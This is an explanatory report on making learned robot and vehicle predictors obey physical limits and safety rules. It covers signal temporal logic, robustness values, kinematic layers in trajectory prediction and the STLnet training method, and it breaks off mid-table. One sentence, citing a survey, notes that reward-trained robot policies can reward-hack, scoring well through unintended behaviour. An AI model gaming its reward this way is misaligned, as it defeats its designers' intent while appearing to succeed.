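# Physical limits, safety rules and formal specifications for learned predictors in robotics and control

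## Learned predictors, the rules they must obey, and how such rules are written formally

Robots and automatic control systems depend on estimates of what will happen next. A self-driving car must estimate where the cyclist ahead will be in three seconds, and a robot arm's controller must estimate how far a box will slide when the gripper pushes it. Engineers can derive some of these estimates from equations of motion. Where the equations are unknown or too slow to solve, or where the input is a camera image, they increasingly fit a model, usually a neural network, to recorded data. A *learned predictor* is a model of this kind that outputs future states, measurements or actions.

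Learned predictors include both dynamics models and policies. A *dynamics model* predicts a system's next state from its present state and the action taken. A *policy* outputs an action based on the robot's observations. A policy trained on human demonstrations is also a predictor because it estimates what the demonstrator would have done next. *Robotics foundation models*, large pretrained networks that map images and instructions to robot actions across many tasks, are policies too. A running robot operates in a *closed loop*, in which its action changes the surroundings, the sensors measure the changed surroundings, and the next prediction starts from that measurement. An error at one step therefore alters the inputs to later steps.

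A learned predictor can match its data closely and still predict a motion that no machine could perform, or output an action that a safety rule forbids. Research on this problem combines machine learning and control engineering with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Some methods build a rule into the model, some check the finished model against it, and some enforce it while the system runs. Before a program can do any of this, someone has to write the rule as a *formal specification*, a statement with an exact meaning.

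### Why a close fit does not guarantee obedience

Training adjusts a network's parameters until a number called the loss is small. A common loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values, averaged over all examples. This formula contains only the predictions and the recorded values, so a rule affects the loss only as far as the recorded behaviour happens to follow it.

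Suppose the motors of a hospital delivery robot can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 m/s². A network predicts the robot's position every tenth of a second, and each prediction is off by one centimetre. Most users would consider that excellent, and the mean squared error is only 0.0001 m². But if the errors alternate in sign, the acceleration computed from three successive positions is off by 0.04 m divided by 0.01 s², or 4 m/s², which is four times what the motors can deliver.

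Noise in the data makes this worse, because a network that reproduces its training data very closely also reproduces the jitter in the recorded positions. Minimizing squared error can also make a network average incompatible paths. If half of the recorded drives pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, and the inputs do not show which side the driver will take, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the two paths, which runs into the pillar.

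Errors in rare situations have little effect on the mean squared error. Suppose a model's predictions are 2 m off in the 5 of 10,000 recorded moments when a person steps out of a doorway, and 0.1 m off in the rest. Its mean squared error is about 0.012 m², compared with 0.010 m² for a model that is 0.1 m off in every moment, including those at the doorway. A developer comparing the two numbers could easily attribute the difference to chance.

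According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), the well-known weaknesses of neural robot policies include poor generalisation outside the training conditions and vulnerability to inputs that an adversary has chosen to mislead the network. The survey adds that policies trained with a reward function instead of demonstrations can fail through reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by behaving in ways the designer did not want. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a policy may behave safely because its training data contained safe behaviour, but that nothing guarantees this in every situation. More data and a larger network usually lower the average error, and probably the number of rule violations, but they put no bound on the violations that remain.

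### Physical limits and application requirements

The hospital robot is subject to two kinds of rules. Its motors cannot accelerate it by more than 1 m/s², so a prediction that it will go from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s within one second is false, whatever data the predictor was trained on. Such a prediction violates *physical consistency*, which requires predictions to agree with the limits and laws of the physical system. The hospital also limits speed in its corridors to 1.5 m/s. The robot can drive twice that fast, so a prediction of 2.0 m/s may be accurate even though driving at that speed is forbidden. The corridor limit is an *application requirement*, a rule that is set by a task, a law, a standard or an operator and that the robot is physically able to break.

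The two call for different remedies. When a dynamics model predicts an impossible acceleration, the model is wrong and its developers should change it. If it instead predicts that the robot will exceed the corridor limit, they should not change it to prevent it from outputting such speeds, because someone needs that warning in order to brake. The corridor limit belongs on the policy, or on a component between the policy and the motors.

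Some application requirements have physical causes. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) describe a robot that has to find a television remote control and must also reach a charging station within 60 time steps because its battery is limited. The deadline is an application requirement rather than a physical limit because the robot can miss it. The foundation model handles the search for the remote control, and a separate program handles the charging requirement.

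### From temporal logic to signal temporal logic

Rules such as "reach a charger within 60 steps" concern the order and timing of events. The logic for stating them came from the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove the correctness of programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems, for which correctness cannot be defined by a final result. He reduced the usual notions of correctness to two concepts. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at every moment of every execution. An *eventuality* is a guarantee that whenever one condition arises, a second will follow at some later time.

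He wrote "henceforth always p" as G(p) and "at some time p" as F(p). The combined formula G(p → F(q)) means that every occurrence of p leads to a later q. It can express, for example, the rule that the system eventually grants every request. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, also has operators for "next" and "until". Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with a robot in an office building that must visit two offices repeatedly, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once.

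Pnueli's definition of a system covered programs that drive robots as well as ordinary software, provided that they move in discrete steps. He did not address whether a response comes within milliseconds or within ten seconds. Such timing matters a good deal for a robot, as do quantities such as speed and distance, which LTL can use only after they have been turned into true-or-false statements. Later logics attached time intervals to the operators. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) combined such intervals with conditions on real numbers to create *signal temporal logic* (STL). A signal here is any quantity that varies over time, whether measured or simulated.

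The smallest STL formula is a *predicate*, a comparison that is true or false at each moment. Its general form is f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the values of all signals at that moment and f is a function with a real value. "Speed at most 1.5 m/s" becomes 1.5 − v ≥ 0. The words "not", "and" and "or" join predicates into larger formulas, and three operators refer to time:

- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b time units from now.
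- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one moment at least between a and b time units from now.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds at some moment between a and b time units from now, and φ₁ holds from now up to that moment.

The other two operators can be defined using "until". "Eventually φ" means the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens within the interval. For the hospital robot, "stand still until the lift door is open, which must happen within 30 seconds" is an until-formula with the interval [0,30]. Definitions differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the moment φ₂ becomes true. Yüksel and Aksaray require this, so the robot would have to be standing still at the instant the door counts as open. Other definitions do not, so two programs can give different results for the same recording.

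Formulas can be nested. In a later journal paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of an electronic signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. This second requirement is written as an "always" over 300 units inside an "eventually" over 600, with another "always" around the whole because the trigger can rise more than once.

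In basic STL, a predicate refers to one moment at a time, so a formula over speeds alone cannot limit how much the speed changes from one step to the next. The usual solution is to compute the acceleration first and add it as another signal. The rule "acceleration always between −1 and 1 m/s²" is then an ordinary formula. STL can therefore express both physical limits and application requirements, but a formula does not show which of the two it expresses, so its user has to keep track of that.

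A controller may bring a robot ever closer to its goal without reaching it exactly, just as e^(−t) approaches zero but never equals it. Because formulas are taken literally, "eventually the distance is zero" is false for such a motion. Practical specifications therefore state a tolerance, such as 0.1 m.

### The robustness value

In the logic described so far, a signal either satisfies a formula or violates it. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". They get the same yes-or-no verdict, even though the first satisfies the rule by a wide margin and the second satisfies it so narrowly that adding a little noise makes it violate the rule.

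Their remedy is to measure how far a signal that satisfies the formula is from the nearest signal that violates it, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. For a signal that violates the formula, the measure is the distance to the nearest satisfying signal, with a minus sign. Every signal closer to the original than this distance gets the same verdict.

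In general nobody can compute the set of violating signals, so Fainekos and Pappas calculate a substitute from the parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the version for STL. The *robustness value* ρ of a formula at time t follows these rules:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) at time t |
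| not φ | −ρ(φ) at time t |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, the smaller of ρ(φ₂) at t′ and the minimum of ρ(φ₁) from t up to t′; then the maximum over all t′ |

A program evaluates the formula from the inside out, starting with the predicates. The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of exactly zero puts the signal on the boundary, which Donzé and Maler count as satisfying the formula. Fainekos and Pappas treat it as undecided because the smallest disturbance could make the signal satisfy or violate the formula.

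The computed value can understate the true margin. Suppose a robot at 0 may be anywhere in two overlapping stretches of corridor, one from −1 to 2 m and the other from −2 to 1 m. It would have to move 2 m to leave both, but by the rules in the table its margin within each stretch is 1 m, and the computed value is the larger of the two, which is also 1 m. Fainekos and Pappas use the same numbers, and they give a more extreme case in which two permitted regions meet at a border. On the border both margins are zero, so the robustness value is zero although the formula can never be false. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* writes a geofence in a similar form, as "always inside at least one of these rectangles". Where rectangles touch, a program that accepts only values above zero would reject a harmless position. When each predicate measures a distance, the computed value never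 exceeds the true distance, so the error is on the safe side. The two values are equal for satisfied formulas built only from such predicates with "and" and "always".

### A worked example

The hospital robot's speed must be at most 1.5 m/s throughout steps 0 to 3, which are one second apart, and its distance to the goal must be at most 0.1 m at at least one of these steps. In STL, this rule is G[0,3](v ≤ 1.5) and F[0,3](d ≤ 0.1), where v is speed and d is distance to the goal.

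| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v (m/s) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | |
| Margin 1.5 − v | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | minimum: 0.1 |
| Distance d (m) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | |
| Margin 0.1 − d | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.05 | maximum: 0.05 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the speed margins, 0.1. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the distance margins, 0.05. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness value is 0.05. This is positive, so the robot obeyed the rule. If the robot's speed at step 2 had been 1.6 m/s, the minimum speed margin and the robustness value would both have been −0.1.

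Only one number in the table determined the result. Raising the speed at step 0 from 0.8 to 1.3 m/s would not change the result, which is a drawback for methods that use differentiable forms of STL to train a network on the robustness value.

The last operation also compared 0.1 metres per second with 0.05 metres, which has no physical meaning. If the engineers record the distance in centimetres, the distance margin becomes 5, so 0.1 is now the smaller number and the speed determines the value, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. Changing units can change the size of the result but not its sign. Donzé and Maler prove that if the robustness value is r, the verdict stays the same under any disturbance smaller than r in each of the predicate functions. The same r applies to all of them, whatever their units.

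The predicates therefore need scaling before anyone interprets the size of the margins, and the logic does not determine which scaling to use. One choice is to divide each margin by its limit, which gives about 0.1/1.5 = 0.07 for speed and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for distance, so speed is the tighter condition. Another is to divide by the expected measurement error. If the robot measures speed to within 0.02 m/s and distance to within 0.05 m, the scaled margins are 5 and 1, and distance is the tighter condition. The second choice has a clearer meaning because it shows how many times the expected size the measurement errors could reach before the verdict might change.

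The robustness value barely reflects timing. The robot reached its goal only at step 3, the last step allowed. If its approach had lagged by one second, the distances would have been 2.0, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4 m, and the robustness value would have been −0.3. Donzé and Maler illustrate this weakness with signals that have equal robustness values, although one nearly misses its deadline. They define a second measure, time robustness, as how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

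The table also doesn't show the robot's speed between steps. Starting from 1.2 m/s at step 1, the robot could have accelerated at 1 m/s² for 0.6 seconds, reached 1.8 m/s, and slowed to 1.4 m/s by step 2. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a verdict on samples also holds in continuous time. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change by more than the margin from one sample to the next, and there must be enough samples for the time intervals in the formula. The motors' physical limit of 1 m/s² helps to check this application requirement, because it means that the speed can change less between samples when sampling is faster.

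### Four uses of a specification

Developers can use a specification to shape a model during training. They either add a term to the loss that grows with the violation, or build the network so that it cannot output anything the rule excludes. Building the rule into the network imposes a *hard constraint*, which excludes every violating output. The loss term is a *soft constraint* and only makes violations less likely, because the trained model may still violate the rule where doing so fits the data more closely.

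The same distinction applies to a policy already trained. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* offers a hard and a soft version for policies that pick from a finite list of actions. The hard version predicts the next state for each candidate action and gives probability zero to every action whose predicted state violates the formula. The soft version leaves every action some probability but makes actions with higher robustness values more likely. The argument for the soft version is that the dynamics model has errors, so an action that looks slightly unsafe may be safe, and ruling it out may make the robot fail its task. But the same errors can make an unsafe action look slightly safe. Requiring the robustness value to clear a positive margin, instead of accepting any action that just satisfies the formula, would be the more natural protection against that.

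Engineers can search an existing system for violations by simulating it under many inputs and using the robustness value to guide the search towards inputs with smaller margins. This method, called *falsification*, can show that the simulated system violates a rule, but it cannot prove that the system never does.

A proof that no violation exists must cover every possible behaviour. Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking as a method that explores all executions of a discrete model of the system and ends with either a confirmation or a counterexample. For continuous systems, *reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. This takes a lot of computation and becomes harder as the network and the number of state variables grow. The computed set is also usually larger than the true one, so the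 analysis can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

The remaining use of a specification is at run time, when a *runtime monitor* checks whether the system is meeting it. A *safety filter* also changes or blocks a proposed action that would lead to a violation. Both have to work with a signal that is still incomplete. In the worked example, a speed of 1.6 m/s at step 1 would have let the monitor report a violation immediately, because later behaviour cannot undo a violation of an "always" requirement. The monitor can confirm that the goal has been reached as soon as this happens, but it cannot report that the goal was missed until step 3 has passed. A filter that looks one step ahead is therefore enough for an invariant such as staying out of a forbidden zone, provided that a permitted action is still available. For the charging deadline of Yüksel and Aksaray, the filter has to consider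 the rest of the 60 steps, because an action can make the deadline impossible to meet long before it arrives.

A guarantee from any of these methods depends on a formula, a dynamics model and a state estimate. The formula may not capture what people wanted. A robot can satisfy the worked rule by touching its goal and driving on, and the rule does not mention patients in the corridor. Obtaining good formulas from laws and standards is a separate problem. The dynamics model may also be wrong. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that their method satisfies the specification for deterministic systems with a known dynamics model. This proof does not apply to the hospital robot on a wet floor if its model assumes a dry one, because the robot needs a longer distance to brake than the model predicts.

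A program evaluates the formula on the position that the robot's sensors report, so an error in the state estimate can make the result wrong. The robustness value shows how much error is tolerable. Fainekos and Pappas note that if the true signal stays within a distance δ of the one examined, and the robustness value is larger than δ, the true signal also satisfies the formula. In the worked example, the reported distance of 0.05 m has a margin of 0.05 m. If the distance estimate is accurate to 0.03 m, the robot has certainly come within 0.1 m of its goal. If it is accurate only to 0.2 m, the robot may be 0.25 m away even though the formula evaluates to satisfied. Only a better estimate or a wider tolerance in the rule can remove that doubt.

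## Vehicle trajectory prediction with physical motion limits built in

A self-driving car needs to predict where other road users will be over the next few seconds so that it can plan its own route. This task is called *trajectory prediction*. A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each point. The predictor takes the recent positions of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, usually with a map, and outputs several possible paths for each. Many developers train and test such predictors on Argoverse 2, a public dataset of about 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities. According to *Mind the Noise* (2026), each track in the dataset records a road user's position ten times per second. The predictor receives the first five seconds of each track and must predict the remaining six.

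A predicted path therefore has 60 positions. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) tested HPTR, a 2023 predictor based on the transformer, the type of network also used for language models. They found that 88% of its predicted paths broke a limit on acceleration or sharpness of turning at least once. They then changed the last stage of the network so that it cannot output a path that breaks these limits.

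### Predicting controls instead of positions

The idea comes from *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Uber's self-driving division. It adds a *kinematic layer* to the end of a network that previously output positions. The network now outputs an acceleration and a steering angle for each time step, and the layer uses ordinary equations of motion to compute the car's resulting positions. Because these equations are differentiable, training can still compare the computed positions with the recorded ones and trace the error back to the controls, so the recordings don't need steering-angle labels.

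Cui and colleagues modelled a vehicle with two axles, which requires an estimate of the distance from each axle to the vehicle's centre. Baden and colleagues use the simpler *unicycle model* as defined by Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*. It treats the vehicle as a point that moves only in the direction it faces, so it cannot slide sideways. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the heading φ and the speed v. The controls are the acceleration a and the heading rate ω, in radians per second, and both stay constant during a time step of length Δt. The new state, marked with a prime, is:

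- v′ = v + aΔt
- φ′ = φ + ωΔt
- x′ = x + vS + (a/ω)(Δt sin φ′ + C)
- y′ = y − vC + (a/ω)(S − Δt cos φ′)

Here S = (sin φ′ − sin φ)/ω and C = (cos φ′ − cos φ)/ω. On a straight road ω is zero and dividing by it fails, so for very small ω the model switches to x′ = x + (vΔt + ½aΔt²) cos φ and y′ = y + (vΔt + ½aΔt²) sin φ.

The equations alone do not limit acceleration. For vehicles, Baden and colleagues allow at most 8 m/s² in either direction, as Cui and colleagues did, and a curvature of at most 0.3 per metre. Girase, Hoang and colleagues (2021) also use this curvature limit in *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*. Curvature is the change of heading per metre travelled, so a curvature of 0.3 means a turning radius of 3.3 m, and the heading rate at speed v can be at most 0.3v. The layer enforces the acceleration limit by computing a = 8 tanh(u), where u is the network's raw output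 and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. A raw output of 1 becomes 6.1 m/s², and a raw output of 3 becomes 7.96 m/s². The turning control goes through the same function with its own limit. The layer also reduces the acceleration if the speed would otherwise exceed its maximum at the next step.

Pedestrians can step sideways, so Baden and colleagues modeled them with separate accelerations in x and y and a top speed of 10 m/s. When they used the unicycle model for pedestrians instead, even controls chosen to follow the recorded tracks produced paths that were off by 0.52 m on average.

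In STL, the vehicle limits are G[0,6](|a| ≤ 8 and |κ| ≤ 0.3), where κ is curvature. This formula is a hard constraint because every output of the layer satisfies it. Bounding the controls at each step works because each limit applies to a single step. A rule that links several steps, such as a minimum wait at a stop sign, needs a different method.

Suppose a network without the layer predicts that a car will be at 0, 1.0 and 2.2 m at three moments 0.1 s apart. The car would average 10 m/s over the first stretch and 12 m/s over the second, which implies an acceleration of 20 m/s². With the layer, the car can accelerate at no more than 8 m/s². If it starts at 9.6 m/s and accelerates at that limit, it covers 0.96 + 0.04 = 1.00 m in the first step and reaches 10.4 m/s. In the second step it covers 1.04 + 0.04 = 1.08 m, which takes it to 2.08 m. This is the farthest it can get if it passes the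 1.0 m mark on time, so the predicted 2.2 m is infeasible because of an error of only 12 cm.

### Impossible motion in the recorded data

In the part of Argoverse 2 that Baden and colleagues used for testing, 27% of the recorded trajectories broke the same limits at least once; 11% exceeded the acceleration limit and 23.6% the curvature limit. The highest recorded vehicle acceleration was 202 m/s².

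No car actually moved this way; the positions are estimates from the sensors of a passing vehicle. In *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022) put the typical error for vehicles in Argoverse 2 at roughly 4 to 9 cm, depending on distance. If each position had an independent error of 5 cm, a car at constant speed would appear to exceed the limit of 8 m/s² in about half of all time steps. Only 0.6% of the recorded steps exceed it, so the errors probably drift slowly instead of jumping from one position to the next. This would fit *Mind the Noise*, which describes the tracks as made smooth by offline processing.

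Curvature is more sensitive to position errors, especially at low speed. At 10 m/s, a car travels 1 m per step, and one position has to be 15 cm out of line for the computed curvature to reach 0.3 per metre. At 1 m/s, the car travels 10 cm per step, and an error of 1.5 mm is enough. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute most of the infeasible outputs of their unconstrained networks to slow or stopping vehicles. Many curvature violations therefore probably come from jitter in the tracks of cars that are barely moving. Yao and colleagues smoothed the vehicle tracks before checking them for impossible accelerations and large jumps, and rejected only 0.86% of those in Argoverse 2, but they did not check curvature.

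Baden and colleagues suggest that HPTR learned to reproduce this noise. That can only be part of the explanation, because its predictions break the limits about three times as often as the recordings it learned from. When they retrained HPTR for a shorter time and with a different loss, it was less accurate, and 99.6% of its predictions were infeasible. If copied noise were the main cause, more training would probably make the problem worse. More likely, much of the jitter comes from the network's own small position errors, as in the delivery robot example.

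Before HPTR, *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) reported this problem in several unconstrained predictors. At least 16.5% of their paths had turns tighter than a 3 m radius, even after interpolation with smooth curves.

### The cost in accuracy

The usual accuracy measure is the average displacement error, the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over all time steps. Since a driver may turn or go straight, predictors output several paths. minADE₆ is the lowest average displacement error among six predicted paths. Lower is better, but a predictor can get a good value even if it assigns a low probability to the path closest to the recording.

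| Model | Passes through the training data | minADE₆ | Infeasible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR, official version | 75 | 0.69 m | 88% |
| HPTR, retrained | 15 | 0.82 m | 99.6% |
| HPTR with kinematic layer | 15 | 1.05 m | 0% |
| Final TPK model | 30 | 0.90 m | 0% |

The final TPK model has other changes, including a rule-based score that guides the network's attention to each neighbouring road user. With all the changes and 15 passes, the error was 0.97 m.

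Baden and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. The error rose by about 10%, from 0.82 to 0.90 m, but the final model apparently had twice as much training as the retrained baseline, whose results are identical to those of the version trained for 15 passes. With equal training, the kinematic layer alone raised the error by 28%. Results were worst for cyclists, whose error rose from 1.07 to 1.46 m. For the path with the highest predicted probability, the error differs much less between the retrained baseline (2.64 m) and the final model (2.69 m).

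Comparison with the official HPTR's 0.69 m overstates how much the kinematic layer reduces accuracy, because the official version had more training and a loss based on probabilities. To use that loss, Baden and colleagues would have had to carry a probability distribution through the kinematic layer, which they left to future work. Salzmann and colleagues had done this approximately in 2020 by replacing the equations of motion at each step with a linear approximation. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) builds on *X-TRACK* (2025), a highway predictor with a kinematic layer, and also carries uncertainty from the motion variables to the positions.

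Part of the added error comes from the test itself, which compares predictions with the recorded positions rather than the car's true path. Suppose the recording contains the positions 0, 1.0 and 2.2 m from the example, but the car was really at 2.05 m at the end. A feasible model that correctly predicts 2.05 m gets an error of 15 cm, while a model that predicts 2.2 m gets an error of zero.

To measure this effect, Baden and colleagues steered their kinematic models along the recorded tracks, choosing at each step the controls that came closest to the next recorded position and heading. The resulting paths were 0.206 m from the recordings on average. They treat this as a lower bound on the error of any feasible predictor, but their procedure looks only one step ahead, and controls chosen for the whole six seconds might stay closer. Yao and colleagues removed stationary and implausible tracks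 from the same dataset, then fitted fifth-degree polynomials to eight-second vehicle tracks, with average errors of about 9 cm along the direction of travel and 3 cm across it. However, a smooth curve can still turn too sharply. Cui and colleagues found that 20.8% of the paths from a network that output second-degree polynomials were infeasible.

Baden and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is worthwhile because feasible predictions deserve more trust. Cui and colleagues eliminated infeasible predictions, which had been 26% of the total, without losing accuracy. With their kinematic layer, the position error after six seconds went from 4.25 to 4.21 m, and the heading error fell from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees. However, their training data already followed the layer's equations of motion, because the software that had tracked the recorded vehicles used the same equations. Salzmann and colleagues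 also found that the unicycle model improved accuracy for vehicles. A few centimetres of noise hardly matter in their dataset because its steps are half a second long. Over that time, an acceleration of 8 m/s² allows a deviation of 2 m from constant speed, compared with 8 cm over a step in Argoverse 2.

These results suggest that much of the added error comes from the mismatch between noisy recordings and a model that cannot follow them. Training and scoring the predictor on tracks with the noise removed would test this. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides a way to do so. It fits curves to Argoverse 2 with an explicit noise estimate, because an ordinary least-squares fit would reproduce the noise. Baden and colleagues did not run this test or check whether a car drives better with feasible predictions. A planner that uses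 the predicted speeds and headings of other cars would probably benefit. A few centimetres of jitter would hardly affect a planner that only checks whether two cars will occupy the same space, so the case for accepting a 28% larger error there is weak.

### Feasible paths that are still wrong

The 0% follows from the equations, so it holds for any input, including scenes unlike the training data. But it covers only the limits the developers wrote down, which leave out tyre grip. A car that turns with curvature κ at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of κv². At 10 m/s, the permitted curvature of 0.3 per metre would require 30 m/s², roughly three times what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. If sideways acceleration is also limited to 8 m/s², the curvature limit is too loose above about 19 km/h.

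*FeaXDrive* (2026), which describes a planner for the car's own path, uses a curvature limit that tightens as speed rises. The limit is fixed at low speed, and at higher speeds it is the maximum sideways acceleration divided by v². A fixed limit on the heading rate does not cap sideways acceleration in this way. *X-TRACK* allows 71.26 degrees per second, which at a motorway speed of 30 m/s would mean a sideways acceleration of 37 m/s².

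A predicted path can respect every physical limit and still lead to the wrong place. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictor HPTR with and without a unicycle layer on left U-turns, which did not occur in the training data. The average error was 10.29 m with the layer and 7.42 m without it.

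The equations of motion also contain no information about the road. Salzmann and colleagues found that adding them slightly increased the share of predictions that crossed the road's edge. Giving the network a map made such predictions less common but did not rule them out.

The boundary-guided method of Abouelazm and colleagues adds the road as a hard constraint. A program first finds up to six directions in which the car may legally continue and extracts the left and right edges of the drivable area for each. For every metre along the road, the network outputs two positive weights that add up to one and mixes the left and right edge points in that proportion. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the resulting point lies 70% of the way from the left edge to the right. Such a point always lies between the two edge points, so the network can shape the path freely between the edges but cannot move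 it outside them.

The network also predicts accelerations, which a tanh again limits to 8 m/s². The simulated car then follows the path using pure pursuit, a steering rule that Girase and colleagues had already built into a predictor. The rule aims the car at a point 10 m ahead and computes the curvature of the arc that leads there, up to the limit of 0.3 per metre.

On Argoverse 2, this method had a minADE₆ of 0.95 m, compared with 0.88 m for plain HPTR and 1.10 m for HPTR with a unicycle layer, so it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the physical limits. On left U-turns its error was 3.11 m, and its final position was more than 2 m off in every case. Abouelazm and colleagues also made the maps of 100 scenes deliberately difficult by adding bends and ripples to the roads. On these maps, 66% of HPTR's predictions had at least one point off the road, compared with 1% of the boundary-guided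 predictions. On the original maps, the rates were 1.5% and 0.17%.

With these constraints built in, the model cannot predict that a driver will go the wrong way down a street or swerve onto the verge. The permitted directions are application requirements, so a predictor that enforces them cannot warn the planner when a driver violates them. The same would be true of the hospital's corridor limit. The method also depends on the map, and in 0.28% of the scenes the program could not extract the edges because lanes were missing or the drivable area had gaps.

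The guarantee does not cover collisions either. The kinematic layer treats each road user separately, so two feasible paths can pass through the same point at the same time. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) measured collisions for a car's own planned path. Its planning network had a unicycle model and limits on its controls, but still caused 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles in simulation, where coming within 5 cm of an obstacle counted as a collision.

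They then added a program that checks each finished path for impossible motion, traffic violations and likely collisions. If a path fails, the program replaces it with the most similar passing path from a set of hand-designed manoeuvres, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. Collisions fell to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. The car also became more hesitant, falling well behind the human driver in the recording 29.5% more often.

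Replacing outputs afterwards requires no retraining, and the check can cover any rule that a program can evaluate on a whole path. It works less well for predicting other road users. A check for physical limits alone would reject 88% of HPTR's paths, and simple manoeuvres would replace nearly everything the network had learned. Building the limits in makes more sense for this purpose.

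## Teaching a sequence predictor temporal rules with STLnet

Rules that link several time steps, such as a minimum wait at a stop sign, need a method that uses the whole predicted sequence. In *STLnet* (2020), Ma, Gao and colleagues described an early method for training a forecasting network to follow rules written in STL. They tested it on artificial signals and Beijing air-quality measurements, not on robots. But the algorithm needs only a sequence of numbers and a formula, so developers could apply it to joint angles or wheel speeds.

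### Six types of rule

Ma and colleagues sorted the rules a forecast should follow into six types, with examples from city management. This report adds the robot counterparts in the last column.

| Type | Example in *STLnet* | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable range | Traffic on a road never exceeds the road's capacity | An arm joint stays between its end stops |
| Consecutive changes | The number of people in a mall with few exits changes by at most 1,000 in ten minutes | A wheel's speed changes no faster than its motor allows |
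| Resource constraint | All buildings together receive less than a set amount of energy | All motors together draw less current than the battery can supply |
| Variable and temporal correlation | If ten cars pass one junction, at least ten pass the next within five minutes | If the gripper closes on a box, its force sensor registers contact within 0.2 seconds |
| Existence | At least one patrol car comes near the school every day | The robot docks at its charger at least once per shift |
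| Unusual cases | A Friday concert brings at least 200 more people to a nearby mall within two hours | After someone presses the emergency stop, the speed falls to zero within half a second |

The list mixes physical limits with application requirements such as the patrol rule. A forecaster that always obeys that rule will predict a car even on days when none comes.

### How the algorithm works

The *student* is an ordinary sequence network that receives past values and predicts the next ones. Ma and colleagues used a transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The *teacher* is a program with no trained weights, although the paper calls it a network. It checks the student's prediction against the formula and, if the prediction violates the formula, outputs the nearest sequence that satisfies it. This operation is called *projection*.

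Before training, another program rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives. Each alternative gives permitted ranges for individual values, and a sequence satisfies the formula if it stays within all the ranges of at least one alternative. An "always" operator puts a range on every step in its interval. An "eventually" operator creates one alternative for each step at which the condition could be met.

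The paper's example has steps 0 to 3 and the formula G[0,3](x ≥ 1) and F[1,3](x ≤ 5). The value must be at least 1 at every step, and at most 5 at some step from 1 to 3. This gives three alternatives, one for each step where the value could be at most 5. Suppose the student predicts (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5), which is too low at steps 0 and 3.

| Step required to be at most 5 | Nearest permitted sequence | Total change |
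|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5, 7.2, 1) | 1 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 2.6 |
| 2 | (1, 6.1, 5, 1) | 1 + 2.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 |
| 3 | (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The teacher outputs (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1) because it requires the smallest total change. The student then trains on the loss

β · L(prediction, recording) + (1 − β) · L(prediction, teacher's output),

where L is a distance between two sequences and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the data. If the prediction already satisfies the formula, the teacher returns it unchanged and the second term is zero. In the example, the second term pulls the values at steps 0 and 3 up towards 1 and leaves the other two alone.

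After training, developers can use the student's predictions as they are or pass each one through the teacher first.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

For each rule type, Ma and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial sequences and averaged the results of 25 runs. The table shows how many of the LSTM's predictions satisfied the rule.

| Rule type | Plain LSTM | Trained student | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
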